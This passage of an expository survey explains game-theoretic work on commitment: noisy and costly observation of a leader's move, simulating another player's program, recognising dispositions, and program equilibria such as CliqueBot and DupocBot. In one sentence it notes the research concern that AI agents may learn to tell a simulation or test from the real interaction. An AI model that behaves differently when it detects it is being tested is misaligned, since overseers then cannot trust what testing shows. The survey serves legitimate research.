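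Leaders could learn this from their results. Across the two sessions with ten percent noise, followers played S about 94 percent of the time after s and about 12 percent of the time after c. Against such followers, a leader earns on average about 4.34 from S and 3.84 from C. Leaders did not learn steadily, however. In the second round of the longer session, all eight leaders who had started with C switched to S, although four of them had just earned 6.40, the highest payoff in the game. In the next round, the number of leaders choosing S fell from ten to six.

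The Stackelberg outcome was more common with one percent noise (74 percent of rounds) than with a perfect signal (69 percent). Huck and Müller suspect that subjects with a perfect signal got bored, while the envelopes and the urn kept the other groups more attentive. Leaders chose C 23 times under a perfect signal, and only three of those choices followed a bad experience with S. The experimenters had the impression that subjects understood the game after two rounds and then tried something different for a change. This explanation rests on watching the participants, and Huck and Müller mention a wish for fairer payoffs as an alternative.

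### Which equilibrium the experiment supports

The results count heavily against the pure equilibrium as a prediction for experienced players in this game. They give much weaker support to the noisy Stackelberg equilibrium, which predicts that leaders choose S with probability 1 − ε. Huck and Müller could not reject that prediction for the last rounds, but with so few people they could not have rejected many others. Nine leaders out of 11, for example, is statistically compatible with any true share from about 48 to 98 percent. The equilibrium's distinctive prediction for followers is that they randomize after c. In the last round, only one follower received a c at one percent noise and only four did in the longer session, so the data provide almost no evidence about it.

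The same behaviour could also arise without anyone randomizing. In every noisy round but one, the share of leaders who chose C was above the error rate, so a follower who knew that share would have done best to obey the signal. All the choices of C in the last three rounds of the longer session came from the same two people, who explained afterwards that C seemed less risky because it avoided the worst payoff of 1.60. Like high-cost leaders in a market, they gave the other leaders' signals some credibility. Separating this explanation from the mixed equilibrium would require many more observations of followers who receive c while nearly all leaders are choosing S, and Huck and Müller doubted that any budget would cover this.

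They also suggested that moving first might itself draw players towards the first mover's preferred equilibrium, whatever the follower can see. Müller tested this in *The quality of the signal matters* and found that signal quality, rather than knowing who moved first, explains the results.

A game with two actions per player may also overstate the advantage of commitment. *Cournot or Stackelberg Competition?* (Hildenbrand, 2010) reports on a 2006 experiment by Güth and others in which each player in a noisy-leader game chose from 20 quantities. The results largely matched those of earlier experiments with many quantities and a perfect signal, where leaders mostly produced less than the Stackelberg quantity and followers more than their best response. Since the shortfall also appears without noise, it seems to come from the larger choice of actions.

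A possible reason is that, in one of the earlier experiments, a follower who resented the leader's advantage could punish it with little loss. A leader who produces the Stackelberg quantity of 12 earns 72 if the follower responds with its best reply of 6, and the follower earns 36. If the follower produces 8 instead, it gives up only 4, but the leader's profit falls by 24 to 48, which is less than the 64 it would have earned under simultaneous play. In Huck and Müller's game, a follower who answers S with C gives up 1.60 of its 2.40, and few were willing to do so.

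## When observing a commitment costs something

Sometimes a follower must pay to find out exactly what the leader has done, as when a company hires investigators to learn how much a rival is spending. Várdy (2004), in *The value of commitment in Stackelberg games with observation costs*, studied followers who can pay a small fee to see the leader's action perfectly and otherwise learn nothing. In pure strategies, commitment has no value if the fee is above zero.

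As in Bagwell's theorem, the follower is already sure of the leader's action, so it doesn't pay to look. In the market game the leader then plays C and earns 3.20, even if looking costs only a tenth of a cent. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer note that the follower can decide whether to look before or after the leader moves without changing the result, as long as the leader doesn't see that decision. If the follower paid in advance and proved it to the leader, the leader would have a reason to play S. In the market game the follower doesn't want to do this, because it earns more when the commitment fails.

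### Looking half the time

Van Damme and Hurkens showed that mixed strategies can preserve the leader's advantage when the follower sees a noisy signal of the leader's move. Várdy found a similar result when the follower must pay to see the move. If the fee is low enough, a mixed equilibrium preserves the leader's whole advantage.

In the market game, let *k* be the fee for looking and *y* the probability that the leader plays C. A follower who doesn't look plays S, which loses 1.60 whenever the leader has played C. Looking therefore gains the follower 1.60*y* on average before the fee, so the follower is indifferent between looking and not looking when *y* = *k*/1.60. The leader earns 4.80 from S whether or not the follower looks. From C, the leader earns 3.20 if the follower looks and 6.40 if the follower doesn't, so the leader is indifferent between C and S when the follower looks half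 the time.

With a fee of 0.016, the leader plays C one percent of the time and earns exactly the Stackelberg payoff of 4.80. With a one percent error rate, it earned slightly less, 4.78, because followers sometimes misread a leader who had played S. The equilibrium exists for fees up to 0.80. Above that, the leader would have to play C more than half the time to make looking worthwhile, and a follower who didn't look would then switch to C.

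### Commitments that vary by degree

Commitment keeps its value in this way only if the leader has just a few actions to choose from. In *The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly*, Morgan and Várdy (2005) studied contests, in which two players spend money or effort to win a prize and can choose any amount. They proved that any fee for observing the leader's choice, however small, removes the value of commitment in every equilibrium, including mixed ones.

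Suppose two groups lobby for opposite rulings. Winning is worth $300,000 to the stronger group and $200,000 to the weaker one, and each group's chance of winning is its share of total spending. The table gives the outcomes, in thousands of dollars, when observation is free.

| | Stronger group spends | Weaker group spends | Stronger group's profit | Weaker group's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both move at once | 72 | 48 | 108 | 32 |
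| Stronger group moves first | 112.5 | 37.5 | 112.5 | 12.5 |
| Weaker group moves first | 66.7 | 33.3 | 133.3 | 33.3 |

Both groups do better if the weaker one moves first than if they move at the same time. The weaker group holds its spending down to 33.3, and the stronger group, seeing this, spends less too. Suppose the stronger group has to pay $100 to see what the weaker one spent. If it is sure the weaker group spent 33.3, it saves the $100 and spends 66.7 anyway. But if the stronger group will spend 66.7 regardless, the weaker group profits most by spending about 48.8, so it no longer keeps to 33.3. The only stable outcome is the first row of the table, which leaves the stronger group $25,000 worse off. It could avoid that loss if it could commit to buying the $100 inspection.

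The weaker group could give its rival a reason to look by randomizing. In equilibrium, it would do so only if at least two amounts were equally profitable and better than all others. But whatever the probability that the rival looks, each additional dollar adds less to the group's profit than the one before, so any amount between two equally profitable ones would be more profitable than either. The group therefore chooses the single most profitable amount, and the rival can work out what it is without paying to look. In the two-action market game, the leader has no action between S and C that could be better than randomizing over them.

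The result still matters for a firm choosing among many closely spaced outputs, even though few real choices are perfectly continuous. Such a firm can mix only between outputs close together, so learning which one it chose is worth very little to the follower. Only a very small fee would then be low enough.

Morgan and Várdy extended the argument to contests in which each side chooses when to move. A side that waits can tell whether its rival has already acted, but must pay to learn how much the rival spent. Both sides again spend what they would have spent if they had moved at the same time. Morgan and Várdy also noted that the result applies to standard quantity competition between two firms. *The Fragility of Commitment* (Morgan and Várdy, 2013) covers this case and price competition between firms with differentiated products.

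The advantage of commitment survives if the follower pays to see a result that depends partly on luck. In what Morgan and Várdy call a tournament, the second long jumper can see how far the first one jumped, but not how hard the first one tried. Even if the second jumper knows exactly how much effort to expect, they still learn something from the distance. If the fee is small enough, the second jumper always looks, so the first jumper's effort still influences the second's and commitment keeps its full value. In lobbying, a rival can usually observe the effort but not the result. The rival can discover that a group has hired an expensive firm, but nobody knows how effective the firm was until the ruling.

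The second jumper might prefer to be unable to look, because this would remove the first jumper's advantage, but cannot credibly promise not to look. *Do People Make Strategic Moves?* (Poulsen and Roos, 2009) reports a bargaining experiment in which players could commit to not seeing the other side's demand, but learned to do so only after a substantial time.

### Mistakes and partial views

Doubt can come from the leader's mistakes as well as from luck in the outcome. Morgan and Várdy's 2013 paper shows that commitment regains its value under quantal-response equilibrium, a model of limited rationality. In this model, players usually choose better actions but sometimes choose worse ones, and they make a mistake less often the more it would lower their payoff. Mistakes can have this effect in the market game. If a leader who intends S plays C two percent of the time, looking is worth 0.02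 × 1.60, or 0.032, to the follower. At a fee of 0.016, the follower always looks, and the leader earns about 4.77 by intending S. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer point out that private information about the leader's costs can create the same doubt.

Morgan and Várdy (2004) tested this in the laboratory in *An experimental study of commitment in Stackelberg games with observation costs*. According to Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer's summary, the leader's advantage survived when the fee for observing was low and disappeared when it was high. This counts against the pure equilibrium, in which even a tiny fee eliminates the advantage. The result fits the mixed equilibrium, which exists only for low fees, but it fits equally well with followers being unsure of the leader.

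Morgan and Várdy's followers see everything or nothing. In *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, Pelosse (2024) lets the follower choose how precise a signal to buy, as a defendant might when hiring investigators before a trial. The signal shows either the leader's actual effort or an effort drawn at random, and the follower can't tell which. The follower can pay to raise the probability of seeing the actual effort, but the cost rises without limit as that probability approaches one. Pelosse finds that if the leader is more likely to win and precision costs little enough, the contest has a mixed equilibrium in which the leader earns more than with free and perfect observation. The pure equilibria still give the same outcome as simultaneous play.

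This result depends on the assumptions that the leader can have a trusted party draw the effort by lottery and that the random signals then come from the same lottery. A leader who secretly replaced the lottery with a fixed effort could therefore also change the signals the follower receives. In Morgan and Várdy's model, the temptation to make that replacement rules out randomizing. So it is unclear how much of the advantage comes from graded precision and how much from the way the model generates errors.

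### Paying to simulate a program

If a program acts on someone's behalf, others may be able to observe the commitment by running a copy of the program. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) analyses games in which only one player can simulate the other's program to learn what it will do, and must pay to do so. These games differ from those in which programs simulate each other for free.

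The payoffs below, in thousands of dollars, come from a follow-up by Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024), *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*. Bob's program asks Alice for a $100,000 loan, which would produce a $40,000 profit. The program can cooperate and split the profit with her, or defect and keep her money.

| | Program cooperates | Program defects |
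|---|---|---|
| **Alice trusts** | 20, 20 | −100, 100 |
| **Alice walks out** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If Alice can't simulate Bob's program, she walks out, because Bob would gain by defecting if she trusted him. Suppose she can simulate it for a fee *k*, trusting Bob if the program cooperates and walking out if it defects. It still isn't stable for Alice always to simulate and Bob always to cooperate. If Bob always cooperates, Alice can save the fee by trusting him without simulating, and Bob can then profit by defecting.

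They can settle on a mixture. Let *d* be the probability that Bob submits a program that defects.

- Blind trust earns Alice 20(1 − *d*) − 100*d*, and simulating earns her 20(1 − *d*) − *k*. She is indifferent when *d* = *k*/100.
- Cooperating earns Bob 20 whether or not Alice simulates. Defecting earns him 100 if she trusts blindly and nothing if she simulates. He is indifferent when she trusts blindly 20 percent of the time and simulates the other 80 percent.

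| Fee | Bob defects | Alice simulates | Alice earns | Bob earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5% | 80% | 19.4 | 20 |
| 2 | 2% | 80% | 17.6 | 20 |
| 10 | 10% | 80% | 8.0 | 20 |
| 16 | 16% | 80% | 0.8 | 20 |

At a fee of 2, the program cooperates 98 percent of the time, Alice catches a defecting program 1.6 percent of the time, and she loses her money 0.4 percent of the time. Lowering the fee makes Bob submit a cooperating program more often but doesn't change how often Alice simulates. Her rate of simulation has to keep Bob indifferent between cooperating and defecting, and his payoffs don't depend on the fee. Kovařík and colleagues proved more generally that, except at a finite number of fees where the kind of equilibrium changes, the simulator's strategy stays constant as the fee changes, while the other player's changes linearly.

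Alice earns 20 − 1.2*k*, so this equilibrium fails once the fee *k* exceeds about 16.7. Bob benefits from making his program readable enough to bring the fee below that level, but he gains nothing in this equilibrium from reducing it further. For any positive fee, the old equilibrium also remains, in which Bob defects and Alice walks out without simulating.

Kovařík and colleagues proved that when simulation costs little enough, it creates an equilibrium that is better for both players in a broad class of trust games. In these games, a visible commitment by Bob to a definite action would leave both players better off than any equilibrium without it. In other games, simulation can hurt both players. Suppose Alice and Bob could earn 100 each from a joint project, after which Bob protects the money with a four-letter password. If Alice can simulate his choice of password at little cost, she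 will steal the money, so Bob refuses the project and neither of them earns the 100.

The analysis also assumes that the program can't tell a simulation from the real interaction and that Bob deploys the program Alice tested. Kovařík and colleagues list both assumptions as limitations, and expect the first to become harder to meet as AI agents grow more capable.

### Programs that randomize unpredictably

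In the 2023 model, simulation predicts the program's exact action, including the result of any random choice it makes. If the program uses randomness that Alice can't copy, she can learn, say, that it cooperates 99 percent of the time, but not whether it will cooperate with her. Kovařík and colleagues (2024) show that simulation then doesn't help in the trust game.

Suppose Bob plans to submit a program that always cooperates. He can lower its cooperation rate to 99 percent and Alice will still trust it, because trusting it is far better for her than walking out. At a fee of 2, she recovers what she paid to simulate only if the program cooperates at least 102/120, or 85 percent, of the time. But Bob can go even lower, because Alice has already paid the fee when she decides whether to trust the program. She then trusts any program that gives her at least zero from that point on, which requires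 a cooperation rate of only 100/120, or about 83.3 percent.

Bob earns more from a program at this threshold than from any more cooperative one, whether Alice simulates or trusts blindly. He therefore never offers a more cooperative program, and simulating always leaves Alice with a net loss. She stops simulating, which leaves Bob no reason to cooperate, so she walks out. The 2024 paper proves that this kind of simulation can't help in any game where the program sees Alice's action before choosing its own.

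Cooperation can return if Alice can partially trust the program without the program detecting it. In the paper's example, she does this by secretly registering her business somewhere with higher taxes but safer banks. Both players then earn 10 if the program cooperates, but if it defects, she loses 25 and Bob gains 25. After simulating, Alice now prefers full trust to partial trust only if the program cooperates at least 75/85 of the time (about 88.2 percent). Bob wants full trust, so he has the program cooperate exactly that often, and Alice expects to earn 5.88 before paying the fee.

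At a fee of 2, Bob submits this program 92 percent of the time and otherwise submits one that always defects. Alice simulates Bob's program about 31 percent of the time and gives partial trust without checking the rest of the time. On average, she earns about 3.4 and Bob earns about 17.2. Both do better than if they walked away, but worse than the 17.6 and 20 they would get if Alice could predict the program's exact action.

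Unpredictability can also help, because some cooperation depends on privacy. If Bob's program picks its password using randomness that Alice can't reproduce, she can't learn the password by simulating the program, and all 456,976 four-letter passwords are equally likely. A wrong guess would send her to jail, so she leaves the money alone and Bob can safely agree to the project.

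## Cooperation when a disposition is recognised only some of the time

Alice can simulate Bob's program to learn what it will do. People can't simulate one another, but they do form impressions of each other's dispositions from faces, ways of talking and treatment of others. A disposition is a settled way of choosing that someone brings to many situations. It can work as a commitment if the person can't easily set it aside when acting on it would leave them worse off.

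Block and Levine credit Schelling and the philosopher David Gauthier, in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), with the idea that people can detect each other's intentions. The economist Robert Frank applied it to emotions. Levine and Pesendorfer (2001), in *The Evolution of Cooperation Through Imitation*, repeat his example of a person who blushes when lying. Others have reason to believe this person when they don't blush, which is an advantage wherever a deal requires trust, even though blushing seems like a handicap.

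In the Prisoner's Dilemma, someone may be disposed to cooperate with people who seem to share that disposition and to defect against the rest. Whether they benefit from this depends on how often people misjudge each other's dispositions.

### How accurate recognition has to be

Under Block and Levine's cooperative code, a player cooperates after signal 0 and defects after signal 1. Signal 1 appears with probability p if both players use the same code and with probability q if their codes differ.

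With the payoffs given earlier for the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player gets 5 points if the other cooperates, plus 1 point for defecting. If both follow the code, each cooperates with probability 1 − p and earns on average

5(1 − p) + p = 5 − 4p.

Against a player who always defects, a follower of the code cooperates only when the signal misses the difference, which happens with probability 1 − q. The defector therefore earns

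5(1 − q) + 1 = 6 − 5q.

Following the code is an equilibrium if 5 − 4p is at least as large as 6 − 5q, which means

q ≥ 1/5 + 4p/5.

If p is 0.05, q has to be at least 0.24. So a signal that misses three defectors out of four can support cooperation, provided it misidentifies only one honest player in twenty as a defector. The requirement is this low because a player gains one point by defecting and loses five by being recognised. If defecting gained three points instead of one, q would have to be at least 0.62.

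False alarms also reduce the payoff from cooperation. At p = 0.05, each player earns 4.80 on average instead of 5, and in almost 10% of encounters at least one player defects on an innocent partner. Ignoring the signals and always defecting remains an equilibrium no matter how accurate the signals are.

The condition also assumes that everyone else already follows the code. Suppose that only a share *r* of the population does and the rest always defect. A follower earns 5 − 4p against another follower and q against a defector. A defector earns 6 − 5q against a follower and 1 against another defector. The code does better on average if

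*r*(5q − 1 − 4p) > (1 − *r*)(1 − q).

With p = 0.05 and q = 0.9, people who follow the code do better than those who don't once about 3 percent of people follow it. With q = 0.3, they do better only if more than 70 percent follow it. Weak recognition can sustain cooperation among people who already practise it, but it could not help a few newcomers establish cooperation among defectors.

### More rounds, less accuracy

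Block and Levine also let the same two players meet repeatedly after a single signal at the start. For simplicity, they assume that there are no false alarms (p = 0). In the two-round game, a player who gets a good signal cooperates in the first round and copies the other player's first move in the second, while a player who gets a bad signal defects in both rounds.

The most tempting deviation is to cooperate in the first round and defect in the second. It earns 1 point if the signal reveals it, which happens with probability q, and 11 points otherwise, for an average of 11 − 10q. Following the code earns 10, so a q of only 0.1 is enough to remove the gain from deviating.

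With *T* rounds, where *T* is at least two, players with a good signal cooperate until someone defects and defect from then on. A player who secretly plans to defect in the last round gets 5*T* + 1 points if the plan goes unnoticed. If the signal gives it away, the other player defects from the start and the planner gets only *T* − 1. Following the code earns 5*T*, so the plan doesn't pay if

q ≥ 1/(4*T* + 2).

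| Rounds | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate needed if p = 0 | 20% | 10% | 4.5% | 2.4% | 0.25% |

The gain from the final defection stays at one point, but the loss from being recognized grows with every round.

False alarms limit this effect, because under the same code one mistaken signal at the start prevents cooperation throughout the relationship. Two followers of the code lose this cooperation if either gets a false alarm, which happens with probability 2p − p². A player who ignores their own signal and cooperates until the last round, then defects, loses it with probability q. In a very long relationship, q must therefore be at least about 2p − p², or 9.75 percent if p is 0.05. For ten rounds, q must be at least about 11 percent, compared with 2.4 percent when there are no false alarms. A more forgiving code might do better.

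### Why noise does less damage here

In Bagwell's game, the follower is sure that the leader has kept to the commitment and so ignores any signal to the contrary. Block and Levine's players are just as sure of each other, because in equilibrium everyone follows the code and every bad signal is a false alarm. They still defect after a bad signal, because they chose their codes before the signals arrived and can't change them afterwards.

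But commitment would still have failed in the market game if the follower had bound its response in advance and the leader couldn't see the follower's plan. A follower who expected S would have bound itself to ignore the signal.

Codes of conduct differ from such a plan because the other player receives a signal about them. A player who decides to ignore bad signals has adopted a different code, so the other player receives a bad signal with probability q instead of p. With p = 0.05 and q = 0.3, following the code earns 4.80 and always defecting earns 4.50, while ignoring bad signals and always cooperating earns 3.50.

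With perfect signals, the same three choices earn 5, 1 and 0, and slight noise can't reverse such large gaps. In the market game, by contrast, the follower earned exactly the same from acting on a perfect signal as from ignoring it, so even the slightest noise made ignoring it the better choice.

In the one-round Prisoner's Dilemma, the commitment to cooperate after a good signal matters most. Players would punish after a bad signal even without a commitment, since defecting gains them a point even if the signal is wrong. A player who cooperates after a good signal loses a point, so players who could reconsider at that moment would defect. In longer games, punishment needs to be binding too. In a ten-round game, a player who receives a false alarm while their partner receives a good signal gets 15 points by following the code and could get 50 by ignoring the alarm.

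In an earlier version of their paper, Block and Levine say they don't require subgame perfection because they consider such refinements neither robust nor empirically relevant. They add that their equilibria are mostly strict, meaning that a player who deviates gets a lower payoff, and that strict equilibria pass the standard tests anyway. This reply works if the players' only choice is which code to adopt. It doesn't show that a person who has just received a signal will do what the code prescribes.

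Levine and Pesendorfer suggest that people might keep to a strategy because it is a rule of thumb that they use in many situations and that takes too much effort to change for a single encounter. Others can recognise the rule because they have watched earlier encounters, or because it affects the person's language or gestures. The argument is more convincing for everyday favours than for a single decision about a fortune, where the gain from breaking a habit can easily outweigh the effort. Block and Levine (2016), in *A folk theorem with codes of conduct and communication*, mention firmer kinds of commitment, such as an agent with an irreversible pay scheme or an automated trading program.

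The 2016 paper also considers groups in which some members can recognize a deviator with certainty and the others have to rely on what they are told. Block and Levine prove that cooperation can survive if at least two people observe each player and everyone can make public statements. With a single observer, a deviator could accuse the observer in return, and the rest of the group would not know whom to punish. Observers report truthfully because the code also covers what they say, so a false report is a detectable deviation.

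### Which dispositions spread by imitation

A population may seldom reach an equilibrium that would be stable once everybody had adopted it. Levine and Pesendorfer studied this with a model in which players change strategy one at a time. A player who changes usually adopts the most successful strategy in use, sometimes copies another player at random, and much more rarely tries a strategy that nobody is using. If players can recognise their own strategy in others without error, the population ends up cooperating fully.

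When recognition is imperfect, the outcome depends on contests between pairs of strategies. A new strategy has to spread by random copying until it earns more than the old one. If a strategy earns more than any rival whenever at least half the population follows it, it has to spread less by chance to take over than a rival would to displace it. In the long run, players therefore respond to each signal as though half the population followed a different strategy, even though nearly everyone follows the same one.

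Let P be the probability of a given signal when two players use the same strategy, and Q its probability when they use different ones. In games like this Prisoner's Dilemma, where each action has a fixed cost to the player and a fixed benefit to the other, the surviving strategy picks the action with the highest value of

(P − Q) × benefit to the other − (P + Q) × cost to oneself.

Here a cooperator gives the other player 5 points and loses 1. After a good signal, P is 1 − p and Q is 1 − q, so the surviving strategy cooperates only if q > 1/3 + 2p/3. Setting *r* to one half in the earlier inequality gives the same condition. At p = 0.05, the detection rate q must exceed about 37 percent. If it is between 24 and 37 percent, cooperation is an equilibrium, but imitation leads the population to defection in the long run.

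In the published version, *The evolution of cooperation through imitation* (2007), Levine and Pesendorfer conclude that outcomes become more efficient as information becomes more accurate. But poor information can leave players worse off than no information. In one example, players can trade, refuse to trade, or take a hostile action that harms both sides. At some levels of accuracy, they refuse to trade after a good signal and turn hostile after a bad one. They would all be better off without signals, because they would then just refuse to trade.

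### Players who expect to be seen through

A player might also cooperate for fear of being found out. In *Game Theory with Translucent Players* (Halpern and Pass, 2013), two firms each decide whether to sue the other. Suing brings a small reward and being sued brings a large penalty, so the firms face a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each must discuss its decision with its board, and the discussion may leak. A firm that expects the other to sue in response to a leak will not sue if the leak probability times the penalty exceeds the reward. With a reward of 1 and a penalty of 5, the leak probability must exceed 20 percent, the same as Block and Levine's threshold when there are no false alarms.

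Halpern and Pass call a player translucent if she believes that the others might change their strategies if she changed hers. When firms can sue each other, nobody has to commit to punishing, because a firm that learns it is about to be sued gains by suing back. However, a firm that can still change its mind after the last opportunity for a leak can sue without risking this response.

Translucency allows cooperation but does not guarantee it. Halpern and Pass asked which strategies remain possible if every player is rational and believes the others would stay rational even if that player switched strategies. If players may hold any beliefs about how others would react, these assumptions rule out a strategy only when its best possible payoff is below another strategy's worst possible payoff. The test is then repeated on the remaining strategies. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating can earn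 up to 5 and defecting can earn as little as 1, so neither is ruled out.

Capraro and Halpern (2014), in *Translucent Players*, use the idea to explain why many people cooperate in one-off, anonymous experiments. Suppose a player thinks the other will cooperate with probability β, but would notice a planned defection with probability α and defect too. If cooperating costs *c* and gives the other player a benefit *b*, cooperating earns β*b* − *c* and defecting earns (1 − α)β*b*. The player should cooperate if

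αβ*b* ≥ *c*.

With a benefit of 5 and a cost of 1, cooperating is worthwhile for someone who expects cooperation 80 percent of the time only if α, the chance of being noticed, is at least 25 percent. The minimum rises to 40 percent for someone who expects cooperation half the time. Someone who expects it less than 20 percent of the time should defect even if they are certain to be noticed.

The condition fits the experimental finding that people cooperate more when the benefit is larger and the cost smaller. The same reasoning can explain why people contribute more to a common pool in larger groups. Suppose each dollar contributed returns 50 cents to every member, so a player who withholds a dollar saves 50 cents. If α is 25 percent and β is 80 percent, withholding makes each other member 20 percentage points less likely to contribute, which costs the player 10 cents on average. Contributing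 is then worthwhile if there are at least five other members.

Participants in these experiments usually play through computers, so they can't see signs such as blushing in each other. Capraro and Halpern reply that people bring beliefs from everyday life into the laboratory, where those beliefs are arguably wrong. They cite studies in which pictures of watching eyes made people more generous and less likely to litter. But their argument leaves α and β free, so it explains the direction of the experimental results better than their size. An account based on mistaken beliefs also gives little reason to expect cooperation from people who know exactly how visible they are.

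Game theorists had studied leaks much earlier. *Information leakage forces cooperation* (Matsui, 1989) analysed a repeated two-player game with some probability of espionage. In *Games with espionage* (Solan and Yariv, 2004), one player can buy noisy information about how the other has decided to respond.

### Defectors who imitate cooperators

A blush is informative only if dishonest people can't suppress it. When Levine and Pesendorfer added to their model a strategy that no one can tell apart from any other and that always takes the action that requires the least sacrifice, cooperation disappeared. Arthur Robson and Larry Samuelson make a more general form of this objection. They point out that evolution also shapes the signals people give of their feelings, and write, "We cannot simply assume that mimicry is impossible" (quoted in Heller and Mohlin, 2019, *Coevolution of Deception and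 Preferences*).

One reply is that deception can lower a defector's payoff. Suppose there are no false alarms, and a defector must give up *k* points to pass as a cooperator but is still recognized with probability *q*. The defector earns 6 − 5*q* − *k*, so imitation brings no gain if *k* is at least 1 − 5*q*. To protect cooperation, the disguise must take away at least one point if nobody can recognize a mimic, but only half a point if people recognize one mimic in ten.

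Bachi, Ghosh and Neeman (2014) studied two-player games in which deceivers may give themselves away. Block and Levine summarised the result in 2015 as showing that a sufficiently high cost of deception may widen the range of achievable payoffs, but in 2016 they contradicted this by attributing a wide range of equilibria to a sufficiently low cost. The calculation for the Prisoner's Dilemma supports the 2015 summary. Block and Levine also note that Bachi and colleagues leave out false alarms, in which an honest player appears to be lying.

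*Communication with endogenous deception costs* (2023) models a sender who wants to influence a listener, and uses the cost of deception to measure the strength of the sender's commitment. Varying this cost lets the model cover the range from cheap talk, where the sender has no commitment, to full commitment.

In Heller and Mohlin's model, people's preferences evolve together with their ability to deceive. Each person has a level of cognitive sophistication, and higher levels reduce their payoff more. When two people meet, the more sophisticated one has some chance of deceiving the other. A successful deceiver can make the other person believe anything about what the deceiver will do. If the deception fails, or if both have the same level, they see each other's preferences perfectly. Types with higher payoffs become more common.

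In this model, cooperation is stable in the Prisoner's Dilemma if and only if the gain from defecting on a cooperator is no greater than the effective cost of deception. The effective cost is the lowest ratio, among the higher levels, of a level's cost to its probability of deceiving someone at the lowest level. Here the gain from defecting is one point. If a level costs 0.3 points and deceives half the time, the effective cost is at most 0.6, so mimics can invade. If the level with the lowest ratio costs 0.6 points and deceives half the time, the effective cost is 1.2, so cooperation is stable. Nobody in the stable population invests in deception, because the expected gain wouldn't exceed the cost.

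When players sacrifice too little of their payoff to deceive others, the model has no stable outcome for the Prisoner's Dilemma. Cooperation is unstable, and so is universal defection, because a small group could behave like everyone else towards outsiders while recognising and cooperating with its own members, and would then earn more than the rest. Robson described this "secret handshake" in 1990.

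The handshake works because people who don't deceive each other can see each other's preferences perfectly, and Heller and Mohlin stress how much depends on this assumption. Their model makes deception very powerful but honest recognition free of error, so their main result doesn't cover a population in which honest people often misread each other. In *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton argue that another common assumption in models of evolving preferences, that people always play a Nash equilibrium given what they want, artificially restricts the strategies people might use.

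## Programs that see each other's code only in part

A program's code determines what it does, so another program that can read the code could in principle predict its behavior exactly, whereas people's faces and habits are an uncertain guide to what they will do. Game theorists first studied programs that can read each other's code in full, and later studied programs that get only a rough idea of it.

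### Full access to the code

In a program game, each player submits a program to play on their behalf. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) defines a version for the Prisoner's Dilemma in which each program receives the other's code and returns "cooperate" or "defect", possibly at random. A program that never finishes can count as defecting. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this game.

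The simplest cooperative program, CliqueBot, cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. With the earlier payoffs of 5 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, two CliqueBots earn 5 each. If a player submits any other program against CliqueBot, CliqueBot defects and that player earns at most 1, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium even though the players meet only once.

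Moshe Tennenholtz generalised this idea in 2004. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) states his result as follows: program equilibria can produce any payoffs that the players could reach by randomizing independently, provided that each player gets at least their minimax payoff. This is the lowest payoff that the others can force on a player who responds as well as possible, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma it is 1. Economists call results of this kind folk theorems. To reach a given outcome, each program plays its intended strategy if the other's code is exactly what it expects, and otherwise does whatever hurts the other player most. The outcome can be unfair. If one program always cooperates and the other cooperates 60 percent of the time, the first player earns 3 and the second earns 5.4. This is still an equilibrium, because either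 player would get at most 1 by switching programs.

CliqueBot can't tell a hostile program from a friendly one that looks different. If two people write their own versions with different variable names, the programs defect on each other. Errors in reading the code have a similar effect. Suppose the program has 1,000 characters and a reader has a 0.1 percent chance of misreading each one. CliqueBot then recognises its copy only about 37 percent of the time. Cooperation remains an equilibrium, since a defector is still almost never mistaken for a copy, but each player's average payoff falls from 5 to about 2.47.

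### Programs that look for proofs

Critch, Dennis and Russell introduced DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", in 2022. It responds to what the other program does rather than how that program is written. It searches for a proof, up to some maximum length, that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

Two copies of DupocBot cooperate with each other, even though each cooperates only if it can prove that the other does. Duclaux and colleagues explain why this seemingly circular reasoning leads to cooperation.

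1. Suppose a short enough proof exists that DupocBot cooperates with its copy.
2. DupocBot would find this proof and cooperate, so the statement would be true.
3. The proof system can itself prove this conditional: if there is a short enough proof that DupocBot cooperates with its copy, then it does cooperate.
4. By Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic from 1955, a system that can prove such a conditional can also prove the statement itself. A version of the theorem for proofs of limited length guarantees that both copies find a proof if they search far enough.

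DupocBot cooperates only after proving that the other program will cooperate, so nobody can exploit it if the proof system proves only true statements. A pair of DupocBots is therefore a program equilibrium, and small differences in how people write the programs need not prevent cooperation.

But DupocBot does not cooperate with every program that cooperates with it. CupodBot cooperates unless it can prove that the other program will defect. Duclaux and colleagues settled an open problem by proving that DupocBot defects against CupodBot while CupodBot cooperates. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns one program into the other, and turns any proof into an equally long proof of the swapped statement. The two programs must therefore take opposite actions, and since no program can exploit DupocBot, it must be the one that defects.

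DupocBot is protected only if the code it reads matches the code its opponent runs. If a single error turns "defect" into "cooperate" in the code it reads, DupocBot can correctly prove that this program cooperates, and then cooperate with an opponent that defects. The method also requires code that a program can reason about, and Cooper and colleagues point out that it may be impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network.

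### Programs that simulate each other

In 2019, Oesterheld proposed a program that runs its opponent instead of reasoning about it. With a small probability *s*, the program cooperates without running the opponent. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent and copies its action. When two of these programs meet, each simulation may start another, but eventually one simulated program cooperates without starting a new simulation, and the others copy it in turn. If *s* is 5 percent, a player who submits a program that always defects earns 1.25 on average against this program.

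Because this program responds only to behaviour, it treats a rewritten copy exactly like the original. But errors accumulate along the chain of simulations. With *s* at 5 percent, a chain contains 20 programs on average. If each simulation returns the wrong action with probability ε = 0.01 because the code it runs is slightly wrong, two copies cooperate only about 86 percent of the time.

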